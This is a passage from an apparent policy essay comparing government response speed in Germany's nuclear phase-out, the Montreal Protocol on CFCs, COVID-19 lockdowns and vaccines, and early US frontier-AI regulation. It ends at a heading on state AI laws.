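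Protest also affected costs, however. Lawsuits and sudden rule changes lengthened construction, and utilities paid interest on their loans for every extra year. The lawsuits and rule changes also made investors nervous, which raised the cost of borrowing. An economist who attributes a cancelled reactor to high costs may therefore be including some of the effect of protest. Delay also gave utilities time to discover that their demand forecasts were wrong, and in those cases it probably saved them money.

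Nobody has shown convincingly how much each of these causes contributed to the slowdown. Economics probably explains most of the American collapse, given its timing. Protest explains more of the slowdown in West Germany, where the gap in licences followed court orders and splits in the governing parties. Germany imported 58% of its energy and France 75%, according to Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*. Since both relied heavily on imports, a difference in need is unlikely to explain how far their programmes diverged.

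### Germany's exit, 1986 to 2023

On 26 April 1986, an explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, spread radioactive fallout across Europe. Koopmans and Duyvendak counted protests in one national newspaper in each of four countries. The number rose sharply in West Germany and slightly in France and Switzerland, and did not change in the Netherlands. Radiation levels do not explain the pattern. German activists were already campaigning against a nuclear reprocessing plant in Bavaria, and had brought 80,000 people to a demonstration less than a month earlier. German authorities also contradicted one another. The federal government said there was no acute danger, while several states banned the sale of fresh vegetables and closed playgrounds. French and German officials differed too. Lettuces stayed in the ground in Kehl, on the German bank of the Rhine, while officials across the bridge in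 Strasbourg declared very similar lettuces harmless.

That autumn the Social Democrats, by then in opposition, resolved to end nuclear power within ten years. They returned to office in 1998 in coalition with the Greens, who had grown partly out of the anti-nuclear movement. The coalition negotiated a phase-out with the utilities and put it into law in 2002, 27 years after the occupation at Wyhl and 16 after Chernobyl. The law banned new reactors and limited how much more electricity each existing one could produce before it closed, which implied that the last would shut in the early 2020s.

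In 2010 a conservative-liberal coalition under Angela Merkel extended the lives of Germany's reactors by an average of twelve years, despite large demonstrations. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Within days Merkel ordered the oldest reactors to shut for three months. Two weeks after the accident, more than 200,000 people marched in German cities. The next day her party lost Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for almost six decades, to a coalition led by the Greens. That summer, parliament voted by a large majority to keep eight of the seventeen reactors closed and to shut the rest by the end of 2022. After Russia cut off gas supplies, the government let the last three run through one more winter, and they closed on 15 April 2023.

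When the accident happened, the German public had been arguing about nuclear power for 35 years, and two large parties were ready to benefit from it. Neither protest nor the accident alone produced the reversal of 2011. Protest had failed to stop the extension only months before, and France and Britain kept their reactors after the same accident.

### What the phase-out cost

In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used machine learning and hourly data on power plant operation to estimate how much each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. They then compared those estimates with actual output to measure the effect of the closures. They found that coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost electricity.

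Jarvis and colleagues put the social cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution from burning fossil fuels. Their 2019 draft gave a higher figure, about $12 billion a year, and estimated 1,100 extra deaths a year, which Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) helped to publicise. The draft attributed over 70% of the cost to these deaths, or roughly $7.6 million or more per death. The total therefore depends heavily on the value economists assign to a life and on how many deaths they expect from a given amount of pollution.

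Supporters of the exit point out that wind and solar power grew quickly, and that Germany burned much less coal by the end of the decade than at the start. But the same wind and solar power could have replaced more coal if the reactors had kept running, so this does not refute the estimate. A stronger objection is that the exit may have encouraged investment in renewables, an effect that a model of how existing plants run from hour to hour would probably miss. The yearly cost also shrinks as coal plants close, so multiplying it by the number of years since 2011 would overstate the total.

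Others object that an average cannot account for a disaster that makes a region uninhabitable. Jarvis and colleagues reply that the benefits of the exit would exceed its costs only if policymakers significantly overestimated the risk or cost of an accident. Someone willing to sacrifice a great deal to rule out a catastrophe may still disagree, but should know that the exit causes hundreds of deaths a year if the estimates are even roughly right.

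### Whether refusing a technology can be coherent

Germany's exit from nuclear power did what its supporters wanted, and the government enforced it and was able to adjust it in the winter of 2022. It did badly on durability, because one government undid the 2002 law after eight years by extending the reactors' operating lives, then reversed that extension within a year. The Constitutional Court largely upheld the 2011 exit but ruled that the utilities were owed compensation for some of their losses, and in 2021 the state agreed to pay about €2.4 billion. Despite these reversals, the last reactors closed at roughly the time the 2002 law had implied.

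The protesters wanted the same thing throughout. The parties least sympathetic to them caused the policy swing in 2010, though without decades of protest there might have been no exit law to overturn. A better argument for calling the policy incoherent is that Germany also wanted to cut pollution and carbon emissions, yet it closed its reactors before its coal plants, which may run until 2038 under a 2020 law. The exit was a coherent way to remove the risk of a German reactor accident, but it was not coherent as part of an energy policy that also had to protect health and the climate.

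A country can refuse a technology more easily before it has built much. In Denmark, the prime minister put off a decision on nuclear power after polls in 1976 showed strong public opposition. Parliament ruled it out in the mid-1980s, when Denmark had no commercial reactors to close, and the decision lasted for decades. In Kolb's comparison, anti-nuclear movements succeeded most often in countries like Denmark. That fits Collingridge's point that a technology is easiest to control early in its development, though the Danes had to decide before they knew how safe reactors would prove.

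Keeping protesters out of decisions did not guarantee a steady policy either. In 2015 France passed a law to cut nuclear power's share of its electricity from about three-quarters to half by 2025, a target the Socialists had agreed with the Greens before an election. Later governments postponed the target but still closed two working reactors in 2020. They announced plans for at least six new reactors in 2022 and dropped the target in 2023.

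## The ozone layer, 1974 to 1990

The ozone layer is the part of the stratosphere, about 15 to 30 km up, where ozone absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet-B radiation, a cause of skin cancer. In the 1970s scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy it. CFCs do not burn and are barely toxic, so companies had made them since the 1930s for refrigerators, spray cans, foam and industrial cleaning. Every government eventually joined a treaty to give them up, which makes the ozone case the strongest counterexample to the claim that political institutions will fail.

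### From a hypothesis to an aerosol ban

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs were dangerous because they were so stable. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift upwards for decades until ultraviolet light splits them and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules this way.

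Nobody had yet observed a loss of ozone. The manufacturers, led by the American company DuPont, called the theory unproven, though DuPont promised to stop production if good evidence showed a danger to health. Many Americans stopped buying spray cans anyway, and some brands changed propellants. In March 1978, less than four years after the paper, US regulators banned CFCs in nearly all aerosols. The ban caused little disruption because cheap hydrocarbons or a simple pump could replace CFCs. Sweden, Norway and Canada took similar steps, while the European Community settled in 1980 for a 30% cut in aerosol use.

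Then the effort stalled. Other uses of CFCs kept growing, and the Reagan administration shelved a proposal to limit them. The best available estimates seemed to justify waiting. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy 16.5% of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to between 2% and 4%.

### Vienna, the ozone hole and Montreal

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but set no limit on CFCs. Two months later three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about 40% in roughly a decade. No model had predicted this "ozone hole", and at first nobody knew whether chlorine, the sun or a change in the winds had caused it.

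Talks on binding limits began in December 1986. The United States wanted to cut CFCs by up to 95%, and the European Community wanted little more than a cap on production. They compromised on a 50% cut. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the Community signed the Montreal Protocol, and the US Senate approved it the following March by 83 votes to none. The protocol came into force on 1 January 1989.

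The response lag was therefore just under four years for the American aerosol ban and fourteen and a half years for the first binding international limit. Over those fourteen and a half years, the concentration of the main CFCs in the atmosphere slightly more than doubled, so the international response was quick relative to the speed of the problem. To match that relative speed for a capability that doubles every 3.6 months, a government would need a binding rule about four months after the first warning.

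### How the treaty works

The Protocol measured each country's consumption (production plus imports, minus exports) against its own level in 1986. Richer countries had to freeze consumption in 1989, cut it by a fifth in 1993 and halve it in 1998. Developing countries that used very little had ten more years for each step.

Trade restrictions kept countries outside the treaty from undercutting its members. From 1990 members could not buy CFCs from non-members, and later rules stopped them from selling CFCs to non-members or buying refrigerators containing CFCs from them. A manufacturer could not avoid the treaty by moving to a non-member country, because it would lose its customers in member countries. As more countries joined, staying out became more expensive for the rest.

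India and China stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first because both expected to need millions of refrigerators. In London in June 1990, the richer members agreed to create a fund to cover the extra cost of switching away from ozone-depleting chemicals. It started with $160 million for three years and would grow to $240 million if the two countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

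The treaty also requires expert panels to review the science and the available technology at least every four years. The technology panels recruited engineers who worked at companies that used CFCs and who knew where CFCs could be replaced. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), the political scientist Edward Parson gives these panels much of the credit for what followed, because they kept finding that industry could make deeper cuts than anyone had thought practical.

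Members can act on such findings through the adjustment procedure, which tightens the limits on chemicals already on the treaty's list. They receive a proposal at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. They must first seek consensus and can vote only if that fails. The treaty text published by the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the Protocol, required the support of two-thirds of the members voting, representing at least half of the members' total consumption of the listed chemicals. The London meeting replaced the second condition with separate majorities of developed and developing countries. An adjustment binds every member, including any that voted against it, without ratification by national parliaments, and normally takes effect six months after formal notice.

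Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The London meeting adopted adjustments and an amendment on the same day. The adjustments came into force a little over eight months later, on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment, which added more chemicals and set up the fund, had to wait for ratifications. The European Community did not approve it until that December, in the Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 12 December 1991* (1991), and the amendment came into force in August 1992.

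### From half to zero in five years

CFC-12, the usual coolant in refrigerators and car air conditioners, shows what the procedure could do. The treaty limits it together with four other CFCs, weighting each by how much ozone it destroys. The 1987 limits were too weak to stop the damage, because CFC-12 survives for about a century and keeps accumulating even if emissions halve. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calculated that emissions would have to fall by about 85% just to stabilise its concentration.

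In London, members agreed to end consumption by 2000. In Copenhagen in November 1992, they brought the date forward to 1996. These adjustments took effect the following September and, according to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, were binding on all members. The table shows a developed country's limit in three sample years, as a share of its 1986 consumption.

| Version of the limit | 1995 | 1997 | 2000 |
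|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| London, 1990 | 50% | 15% | 0% |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% | 0% | 0% |

Members turned a promise to halve consumption into a near-total ban in just over five years, without renegotiating the treaty. The ban allowed a few exemptions, such as asthma inhalers.

### Competing explanations of the success

*The AI Risk Spectrum (2025)*, a survey of dangers from AI, attributes the Protocol's success to clear scientific consensus, alternative technologies, and money for those who would lose out. The last two are plausible, but the consensus came late. Scientists agreed by 1987 that CFCs could destroy ozone, but they still disagreed about how much would be destroyed and what had caused the hole. Aircraft measurements that tied the hole to chlorine became public two weeks after the signing.

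This timing also casts doubt on the popular view that fear of the ozone hole produced the treaty. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates deliberately left the hole out of their discussions because its cause was unknown. It may still have influenced them, since they had surely read about it in the newspapers. Fear better explains the agreements in London and Copenhagen, by which time the cause was known and ozone was also thinning over populated countries.

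The CFC industry was small enough to regulate. A few dozen factories made nearly all the world's supply, and DuPont made about a quarter of it. Governments could track the factories' output, and negotiators knew whose cooperation they needed.

DuPont's motives for accepting limits on CFCs are still disputed. In 1986 it dropped its opposition to international limits. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Eleven days later a NASA-led panel reported that ozone had declined over the northern hemisphere, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The timing suggests that the evidence changed the company's mind, but DuPont also had a commercial motive. CFCs were a cheap commodity that brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it was well placed to sell more expensive substitutes if governments banned CFCs. DuPont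 decided to stop production after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol, so only its milder change of position in 1986 can help explain the treaty.

The treaty was also a bargain for the United States. The EPA put the American costs at about $21 billion up to 2075 and the benefits at about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the cuts alone, it would still have gained almost $1.4 trillion. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that these figures explain why the United States led on ozone but held back on climate change. The estimates depend heavily on the value assigned to a life and on forecasts ninety years ahead, but the benefits of acting alone would exceed the costs even if the EPA had overstated those benefits tenfold. They explain Europe's position less well, because Britain and France resisted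 deep cuts even though their people also get skin cancer.

Substitutes for CFCs existed for spray cans in the 1970s, but not for most refrigerators in 1987. DuPont had suspended much of its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it when limits were again under discussion. The treaty therefore helped to create the substitutes that made it succeed. Agreeing to limits before those substitutes were ready was risky but reasonable, since chemists already knew which compounds to try.

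These causes all operated at once, so one case is not enough to separate their effects. Climate change is a rough comparison. It has had a strong scientific consensus, regular expert assessments and plenty of public fear, but fossil fuels had millions of users and no cheap substitute for decades, and emissions kept rising. This suggests that the small size of the CFC industry and the affordable substitutes mattered more than the consensus or the fear.

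Consumers who gave up spray cans made the American ban easier, and an environmental group's lawsuit in 1984 pushed the EPA to reconsider the other uses of CFCs. Neither form of protest made policy less coherent. Manufacturers and several governments defended CFCs for more than a decade, but this rigidity ended without a revolution or a disaster on the ground.

### The state of the ozone layer in 2026

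By November 2026, members had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), gives the forecasts from the 2022 edition of the UN's scientific assessment of the ozone layer, which WMO co-sponsors. If policies stay in place, ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

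This trend is hard to judge from a single year. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest by area in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US oceans and atmosphere agency, attributed its size to unusually strong polar winds. One of NOAA's partners at NASA's ozone programme estimated that the hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at their 2000 peak.

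One gap in the treaty is its exemption for CFCs and similar chemicals that factories use up in making other products. Negotiators allowed it because they expected little to leak and production to decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Communications* which found that this use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% of the chemicals escape, compared with the 0.5% negotiators had assumed. The leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years.

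Enforcement has depended on outsiders being able to measure the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although official production was close to zero. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government cracked down. But at their November 2026 meeting, members could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that they also gave the fund $695 million for 2027 to 2029, about half of it left over from earlier years, although their own expert panel had estimated that it needed at least $1.23 billion.

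The Protocol came in time to contain the damage but too late to prevent the ozone hole, which had already formed and will take most of a century to close. In a 2009 simulation by NASA scientists, unregulated CFCs destroyed two-thirds of the world's ozone by 2065. The scientists assumed that production would grow by 3% a year, which is debatable over so long a period, but slower growth would only have postponed much of the loss.

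### Copying the procedure for a faster technology

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) (2023)* proposes that one international body should do all the most advanced AI research while governments ban large training runs elsewhere, and cites the phase-out of CFCs as a precedent. The precedent is weak, partly because refrigerator makers could replace CFCs with gases that cooled food just as well. A very capable general AI model is dangerous because of the same abilities that make it useful, so a safe substitute would have to be less capable or better controlled, and nobody can yet guarantee the control. Also, no country lost a military advantage by giving up CFCs, whereas governments expect AI to provide one.

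Frontier AI resembles the CFC industry in having few producers, because only a handful of companies can afford to train the largest models. That may change as developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power. The same trend would make a fixed limit on computing power weaker every year, whereas a limit on tonnes of CFC-12 does not weaken in this way. CFC emissions can also be detected in the air, while copies of a finished model can spread without leaving such a trace.

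The adjustment procedure looks easier to copy, and some AI rules already let officials change a technical threshold without a new law. Its slowness is a problem, however. A change takes at least a year, because the procedure requires six months' notice before the decision and six months' delay after it. In a year, a capability that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold. Negotiators could shorten both periods, but governments would then have less time to check a proposal.

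The fixed list of chemicals is harder to work around. To limit hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs but strongly warm the climate, members needed a new amendment. They adopted it in Kigali in 2016, and ten years later 22 of the 198 members had still not ratified it, according to allAfrica. A general technology would keep producing hazards that nobody had listed. A treaty could define its subject broadly enough to include them, but then each government would be agreeing to be outvoted on matters it could not foresee.

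Governments accepted the risk of being outvoted on CFCs because the list of controlled chemicals was short and losing a vote would do them little harm. They refused that risk for atomic weapons in 1946, when Baruch asked them to give up the veto. In practice, the Montreal Protocol's members have made their adjustments by consensus. The adjustment procedure saved them years of ratification, but they already agreed on what to do.

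## COVID-19: government under exponential growth, 2020 to 2021

COVID-19 is a respiratory disease that doctors in Wuhan, China, first noticed in December 2019. The pandemic that followed is the best-measured recent test of how governments handle a problem that doubles in days. Confirmed cases in Europe doubled about every three days in early March 2020. Almost every government faced the same virus within a few weeks, and researchers recorded government rules, people's movements and deaths daily.

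The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, and Britain announced a national lockdown 53 days later, a shorter lag than in any of the earlier cases. But an outbreak that doubles every three days doubles more than 17 times in 53 days, whereas CFCs had doubled only about once before governments signed the ozone treaty.

### What a week's delay costs

Suppose 1,000 people in a country have the virus and the number doubles every three days. After a week, about 5,000 people will have it (1,000 × 2^(7/3)). If infections fall at the same rate whenever a lockdown starts, delaying the lockdown by that week will lead to about five times as many later infections and deaths. Locking down a week earlier would therefore prevent about 80% of the deaths in that wave.

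Governments also had to wait to find out whether a measure was working, because infected people took days to develop symptoms and more days to reach a hospital and get a test result. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021) estimated that a lockdown typically took at least nine days to show an effect, and that confirmed cases could grow eightfold in that time. If ministers waited a week before acting, confirmed cases could rise 40-fold before they saw any improvement.

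Early studies, based mostly on data from China, put the doubling time at five to seven days. Even a small difference in doubling time changes how urgent a decision looks.

| Delay | Growth if cases double every 3 days | Growth if they double every 6 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 5-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 9 days | 8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 16 days | 40-fold | 6.3-fold |

Epidemiologists at Columbia University estimated how many deaths the United States would have avoided if the spread of COVID-19 had slowed sooner. They modeled 3,142 counties, linked by commuting and other travel, and used reported cases and deaths to estimate how fast the virus was spreading in each county from 15 March to 3 May 2020. They then reran the model with the same slowdown beginning one or two weeks earlier. In the model, starting one week earlier avoided about 35,000 deaths by 3 May, or 54% of the total (95% confidence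 interval 44% to 64%), and starting two weeks earlier avoided 89%. In the New York area, where the outbreak was worst, starting one week earlier avoided 86% of deaths, close to what the simple arithmetic predicts.

Johns Hopkins NCRC's *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, a review of the Columbia study, cautioned that the study lumped all measures together and applied mainly to dense cities. But other models gave similar results. *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic* reports that in a simulation of Germany, moving social distancing by five days changed total cases at least threefold. Cases that double every three days grow by a factor of 3.2 in five days.

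A more serious difficulty is that people also changed their behaviour without orders. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2020), the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone data to compare visits to American businesses on either side of borders where the rules differed. Visits fell by 60%, but legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of the fall. The Columbia model assumes that people would have kept apart just as strictly a week earlier, when fewer people had died and fewer were afraid. An earlier order alone would probably have saved fewer lives than the model estimates, although official warnings and school closures helped to alarm people.

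*Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* also found that the timing of orders had only a modest effect on how soon cases and deaths peaked, except in regions that acted late. The date of a peak does not show how many people died, so this is weaker evidence against early action than it seems.

### Copying the neighbours

About 80% of the countries in the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, adopted the same four measures within two weeks in March 2020. They would have acted at quite different times if they had each responded to their own outbreak. In *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020) recorded when 36 OECD countries adopted each of five nationwide policies, such as closing schools or restricting travel, and tested what predicted the timing.

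Each time a country in the same region adopted a policy, the rate at which a country that had not yet done so adopted it rose by 32%. A country's own death rate was a poor predictor of adoption, and using confirmed cases instead of deaths did not change the main results. More democratic countries acted more slowly, by about 6% for each extra point on a 100-point index, but this result was only just statistically significant. They also responded more to what their neighbours did.

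Some of this apparent copying may have been a common reaction to the same threat, since the virus also spread between neighbouring countries. Copying could also be sensible, because with a nine-day delay in the data, the French government could learn more about its near future from Italy's overwhelmed hospitals than from French case counts. Sebhatu and colleagues worry that copying led some countries to lock down too early, and that their citizens tired of the rules before they were most needed. Either way, rich democracies imposed drastic restrictions within weeks, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that gridlock will prevent any response.

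### Slow decisions without gridlock

England shows that a government can be late even when almost nobody can block it. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, had a large majority, and a 1984 public health law let ministers order a lockdown without waiting for a vote in Parliament. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, published in November 2025, describes the response of all four British governments as "too little, too late". By 13 March 2020 it was clear that there were several times as many cases as officials had thought. The government issued advice on 16 March and ordered a lockdown on 23 March. The inquiry cites modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July, nearly half of the first wave's total.

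The inquiry attributed the delay to scarce testing, misleading assurances from the health department and a widespread belief that Britain was well prepared. It also found a "toxic and chaotic" culture at the centre of government.

In the second wave, gridlock weakened Northern Ireland's response, but Wales and England were slow to act even without it. Rival parties must share power in Northern Ireland's government, and in October 2020 its divided ministers introduced a four-week lockdown after experts had advised six. That fits Tsebelis's account of veto players. The Welsh cabinet, which usually decided by consensus, took 18 days to act on similar advice, and England waited even longer, until 5 November.

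### Partisan differences in the United States

In the United States, partisan differences were clearer in people's behaviour than in the results of their governors' policies. In *Partisan differences in physical distancing are linked to health outcomes during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), Anton Gollwitzer and colleagues tracked about 15 million smartphones a day between March and May 2020 to measure how much people in each county cut their travel and visits to non-essential businesses. Counties that had voted for Donald Trump in 2016 reduced both by 14% less than counties that had voted for Hillary Clinton. The gap grew over time and remained under stay-at-home orders. Infections and deaths later grew faster in the Trump counties.

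The researchers controlled for counties' income, age, population density and local cases, but they could not rule out every other cause. Surveys of individuals also show partisan differences. Fan, Orhun and Turjeman (2023), in *A tale of two pandemics*, combined phone data with 13,334 survey responses and found that the gap lasted until at least February 2021, even among people at high risk of dying. *Partisan differences in health behaviors can impact respiratory disease dynamics* reports that 57% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats said in May 2021 that they had received a vaccine.

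*Assessing COVID-19 pandemic policies and behaviours and their economic and educational trade-offs* compared US states up to July 2022. States with more Republican voters had more infections and deaths on average, but the governor's party made no significant difference. Republicans governed five of the ten states whose death rates were lowest after adjustment for differences between their populations.

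Partisanship therefore did most of its measurable damage after governments had made their decisions. A distancing rule needs the cooperation of millions of people, most of whom the police will never check, whereas the ozone treaty needed only a few dozen factories to cooperate.

### The test kits and the CARES Act

The US government's worst early failure was technical and bureaucratic. On 4 February 2020 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised a test designed by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. The CDC sent kits to state laboratories, and within days many reported that the kits gave positive results even for samples containing no virus. One component was contaminated and another probably had a design fault.

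Declaring an emergency made it harder to find a substitute. American hospitals and universities could normally use their own tests without FDA authorisation, but the FDA required it in an emergency. Officials let state laboratories drop the faulty component on 26 February and relaxed the authorisation rule on 29 February. By then about three weeks had passed, long enough for a problem that doubles every three days to grow 128-fold.

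South Korea authorised a private company's test on the same day that the FDA authorised the CDC's. By the end of February, several Korean suppliers were supporting about 10,000 tests a day. Britain had a reliable test in January 2020 but too little coordinated laboratory capacity, and had to halt widespread community testing by March, according to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, which covers the inquiry's November 2026 report on testing.

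Congress, which had a reputation for gridlock, moved much faster than the laboratories. Republican leaders introduced their version of the CARES Act on 19 March 2020. The Senate passed the final bill 96 to 0 on 25 March, and on 27 March the Democratic House approved it and Trump signed it. It provided about $2.2 trillion, including payments of up to $1,200 per adult, an extra $600 a week for the unemployed, and loans to small firms, forgivable if the firms kept their staff.

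Veto-player theory predicts this kind of bargain when events make the status quo terrible for everyone. Once conditions improved, the parties disagreed again. The extra $600 expired at the end of July, and Congress did not agree on a smaller replacement until late December.

The payments also offer a limited test of the forecast that emergency income would prevent unrest for only a few weeks after mass unemployment began. Unemployment reached almost 15% in April 2020, but poverty fell from about 12% in 2019 to 9% in 2020 by the official measure that counts government benefits. However, most people who lost work expected to return to it, whereas the forecast assumes permanent job losses.

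### Operation Warp Speed

On 15 May 2020 the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a joint programme of its health and defence departments to develop and supply vaccines. The FDA authorised the first vaccine, from Pfizer and the German company BioNTech, on 11 December. The process usually takes 10 to 20 years, according to *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, in which Hallett, the chair of the British inquiry, summarises its April 2026 findings on vaccines.

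Vaccine developers usually take one step at a time. They test a vaccine for safety in a few dozen people, then find the right dose in a few hundred, then test in thousands whether it prevents disease. They invest in large-scale production only when success looks likely, because they would lose the money if the vaccine failed. They spend most of the time waiting for results and raising money.

The programme removed much of this waiting by transferring the financial risk to the government. It bought doses in advance, so companies knew they would have a buyer. Pfizer, for instance, had a contract worth $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, payable only if the vaccine won approval and the company delivered it. Developers overlapped the stages of their trials, and the programme coordinated several large trials at once, each with about 30,000 volunteers or more. It also paid for manufacturing "at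 risk", which means making doses before anyone knows whether the vaccine works and throwing them away if it doesn't.

Officials spread the risk across six vaccines. If each had an independent 50% chance of failure, the chance that all six would fail would be 1 in 64. Vaccines that work in similar ways tend to fail together, so the programme chose two from each of three technologies. One candidate produced a weak immune response in older people and fell far behind, and another never received American authorisation, but neither setback stopped the programme. The testing effort, by contrast, had relied on one kit from one laboratory and had no alternative when the kit failed.

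Earlier research and high infection rates contributed to the speed, along with money and contracts. Scientists had worked for decades on mRNA, the technology behind the first two authorised vaccines. High infection rates shortened the trials because researchers need a certain number of volunteers to fall ill before they can compare the vaccinated group with the placebo group. Pfizer paid for its own research and trials, so its vaccine might have arrived at about the same time without the programme, though probably with fewer doses for Americans.

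Some old procedures remained in place. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the FDA's advisory meeting on the Pfizer vaccine came almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because of a rule requiring fifteen days' notice of such meetings. The rule can explain only part of the delay, since Pfizer did not apply for authorisation until 20 November and the FDA had to examine the data. Britain authorised the same vaccine nine days before the United States did.

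Vaccine delivery was slower than development. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million Americans in December, but only about 3 million had received a first dose by the end of the year, partly because states had little money to organise the work. About 300,000 Americans had already died of COVID-19 when vaccination began. Still, Hallett cites an estimate that the vaccines saved almost 450,000 lives in England alone by March 2023.

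### Protests against the restrictions

Protests began within weeks of the first lockdowns. On 15 April 2020 thousands of people drove to Michigan's capitol and blocked the surrounding streets, and two weeks later armed protesters entered the building. The governor extended the state of emergency anyway. In January 2021 a new curfew in the Netherlands set off several nights of riots, the country's worst in decades, but the curfew lasted until late April.

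The best-measured effects were on the spread of the virus. In *Spreading the Disease* (2021), the economists Martin Lange and Ole Monscheuer studied two large rallies against restrictions in Leipzig and Berlin in November 2020. A network of coach companies had carried protesters to the rallies, so Lange and Monscheuer compared infections in German districts with and without coach stops, before and after the rallies. They estimated that the rallies led to 16,000 to 21,000 additional infections by Christmas. Coaches stopped where there were more customers, and these districts probably had more people who ignored the rules anyway. Comparing infections over time reduces this bias but may not remove it.

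Other gatherings had smaller local effects. *The health costs of losing political representation* describes research on the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, which was not about COVID-19 restrictions. The research found no extra spread in Washington, where residents stayed at home more, but some evidence of extra cases in counties that more participants came from.

Lawsuits did more than crowds to undo the rules. On 13 May 2020, Wisconsin's supreme court struck down the state's stay-at-home order after Republican legislators sued. Dhaval Dave and colleagues compared Wisconsin with similar states in *Did the Wisconsin Supreme Court Restart a COVID-19 Epidemic?* (2020) and found no effect on distancing, cases or deaths over the following two weeks. Several cities and counties had issued their own orders, and many people were still being careful. The ruling made policy less coherent but did little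 measurable harm in the short term.

### The costs of acting fast

Many critics of lockdowns argue that the real failure was haste, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry partly agrees. Its *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) reports that none of the four governments had planned how to end the first lockdown, or had properly examined how it would affect vulnerable people and children shut out of school. Marsden (2026), in *What we learned from Covid Inquiry report on social care*, reports a later finding that restrictions on care home visits did "immense" harm.

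Fast spending was wasteful too. In *The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program* (2022), David Autor and colleagues estimated that only 23% to 34% of the money lent to small American firms went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. The government had no system for directing the money to the firms that needed it most, and building one would have taken months. Several other rich countries could target their support better because they already had such systems.

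The inquiry still rejects the view that the 23 March lockdown was a mistake, on the grounds that by then the alternative was an unacceptable loss of life. A commentator for UnHerd (2025) accused it of ignoring peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduced deaths. The evidence on voluntary behaviour partly supports that criticism, since a model that attributes all changes in behaviour to the law will overstate the law's effect. But that evidence does not show that waiting was safer, because voluntary caution also saves more lives when it starts earlier.

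The inquiry argues that if Britain had introduced its milder restrictions before 16 March, the compulsory lockdown might also have been shorter or unnecessary. Nobody can test this directly, but Scotland's experience in the autumn of 2020 offers some support. Its government quickly imposed strict local measures, cases rose more gradually, and Scotland avoided a national lockdown until the more infectious Alpha variant spread that winter.

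## The United States government and frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

Most of the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, are American, so the US government can regulate them more directly than any other government can. On 30 May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Others had given similar warnings for decades, but this one came from the people building the technology, so its date is a reasonable starting point for measuring the response lag.

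President Joe Biden first secured voluntary promises from the companies. On 30 October 2023 he signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to require anyone training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to tell the Commerce Department and share the results of safety tests. The lag was only five months, because an executive order needs no vote in Congress. For the same reason, the next president could cancel it alone. Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule requiring regular reports. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a binding replacement.

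### State laws and the attempts to override them

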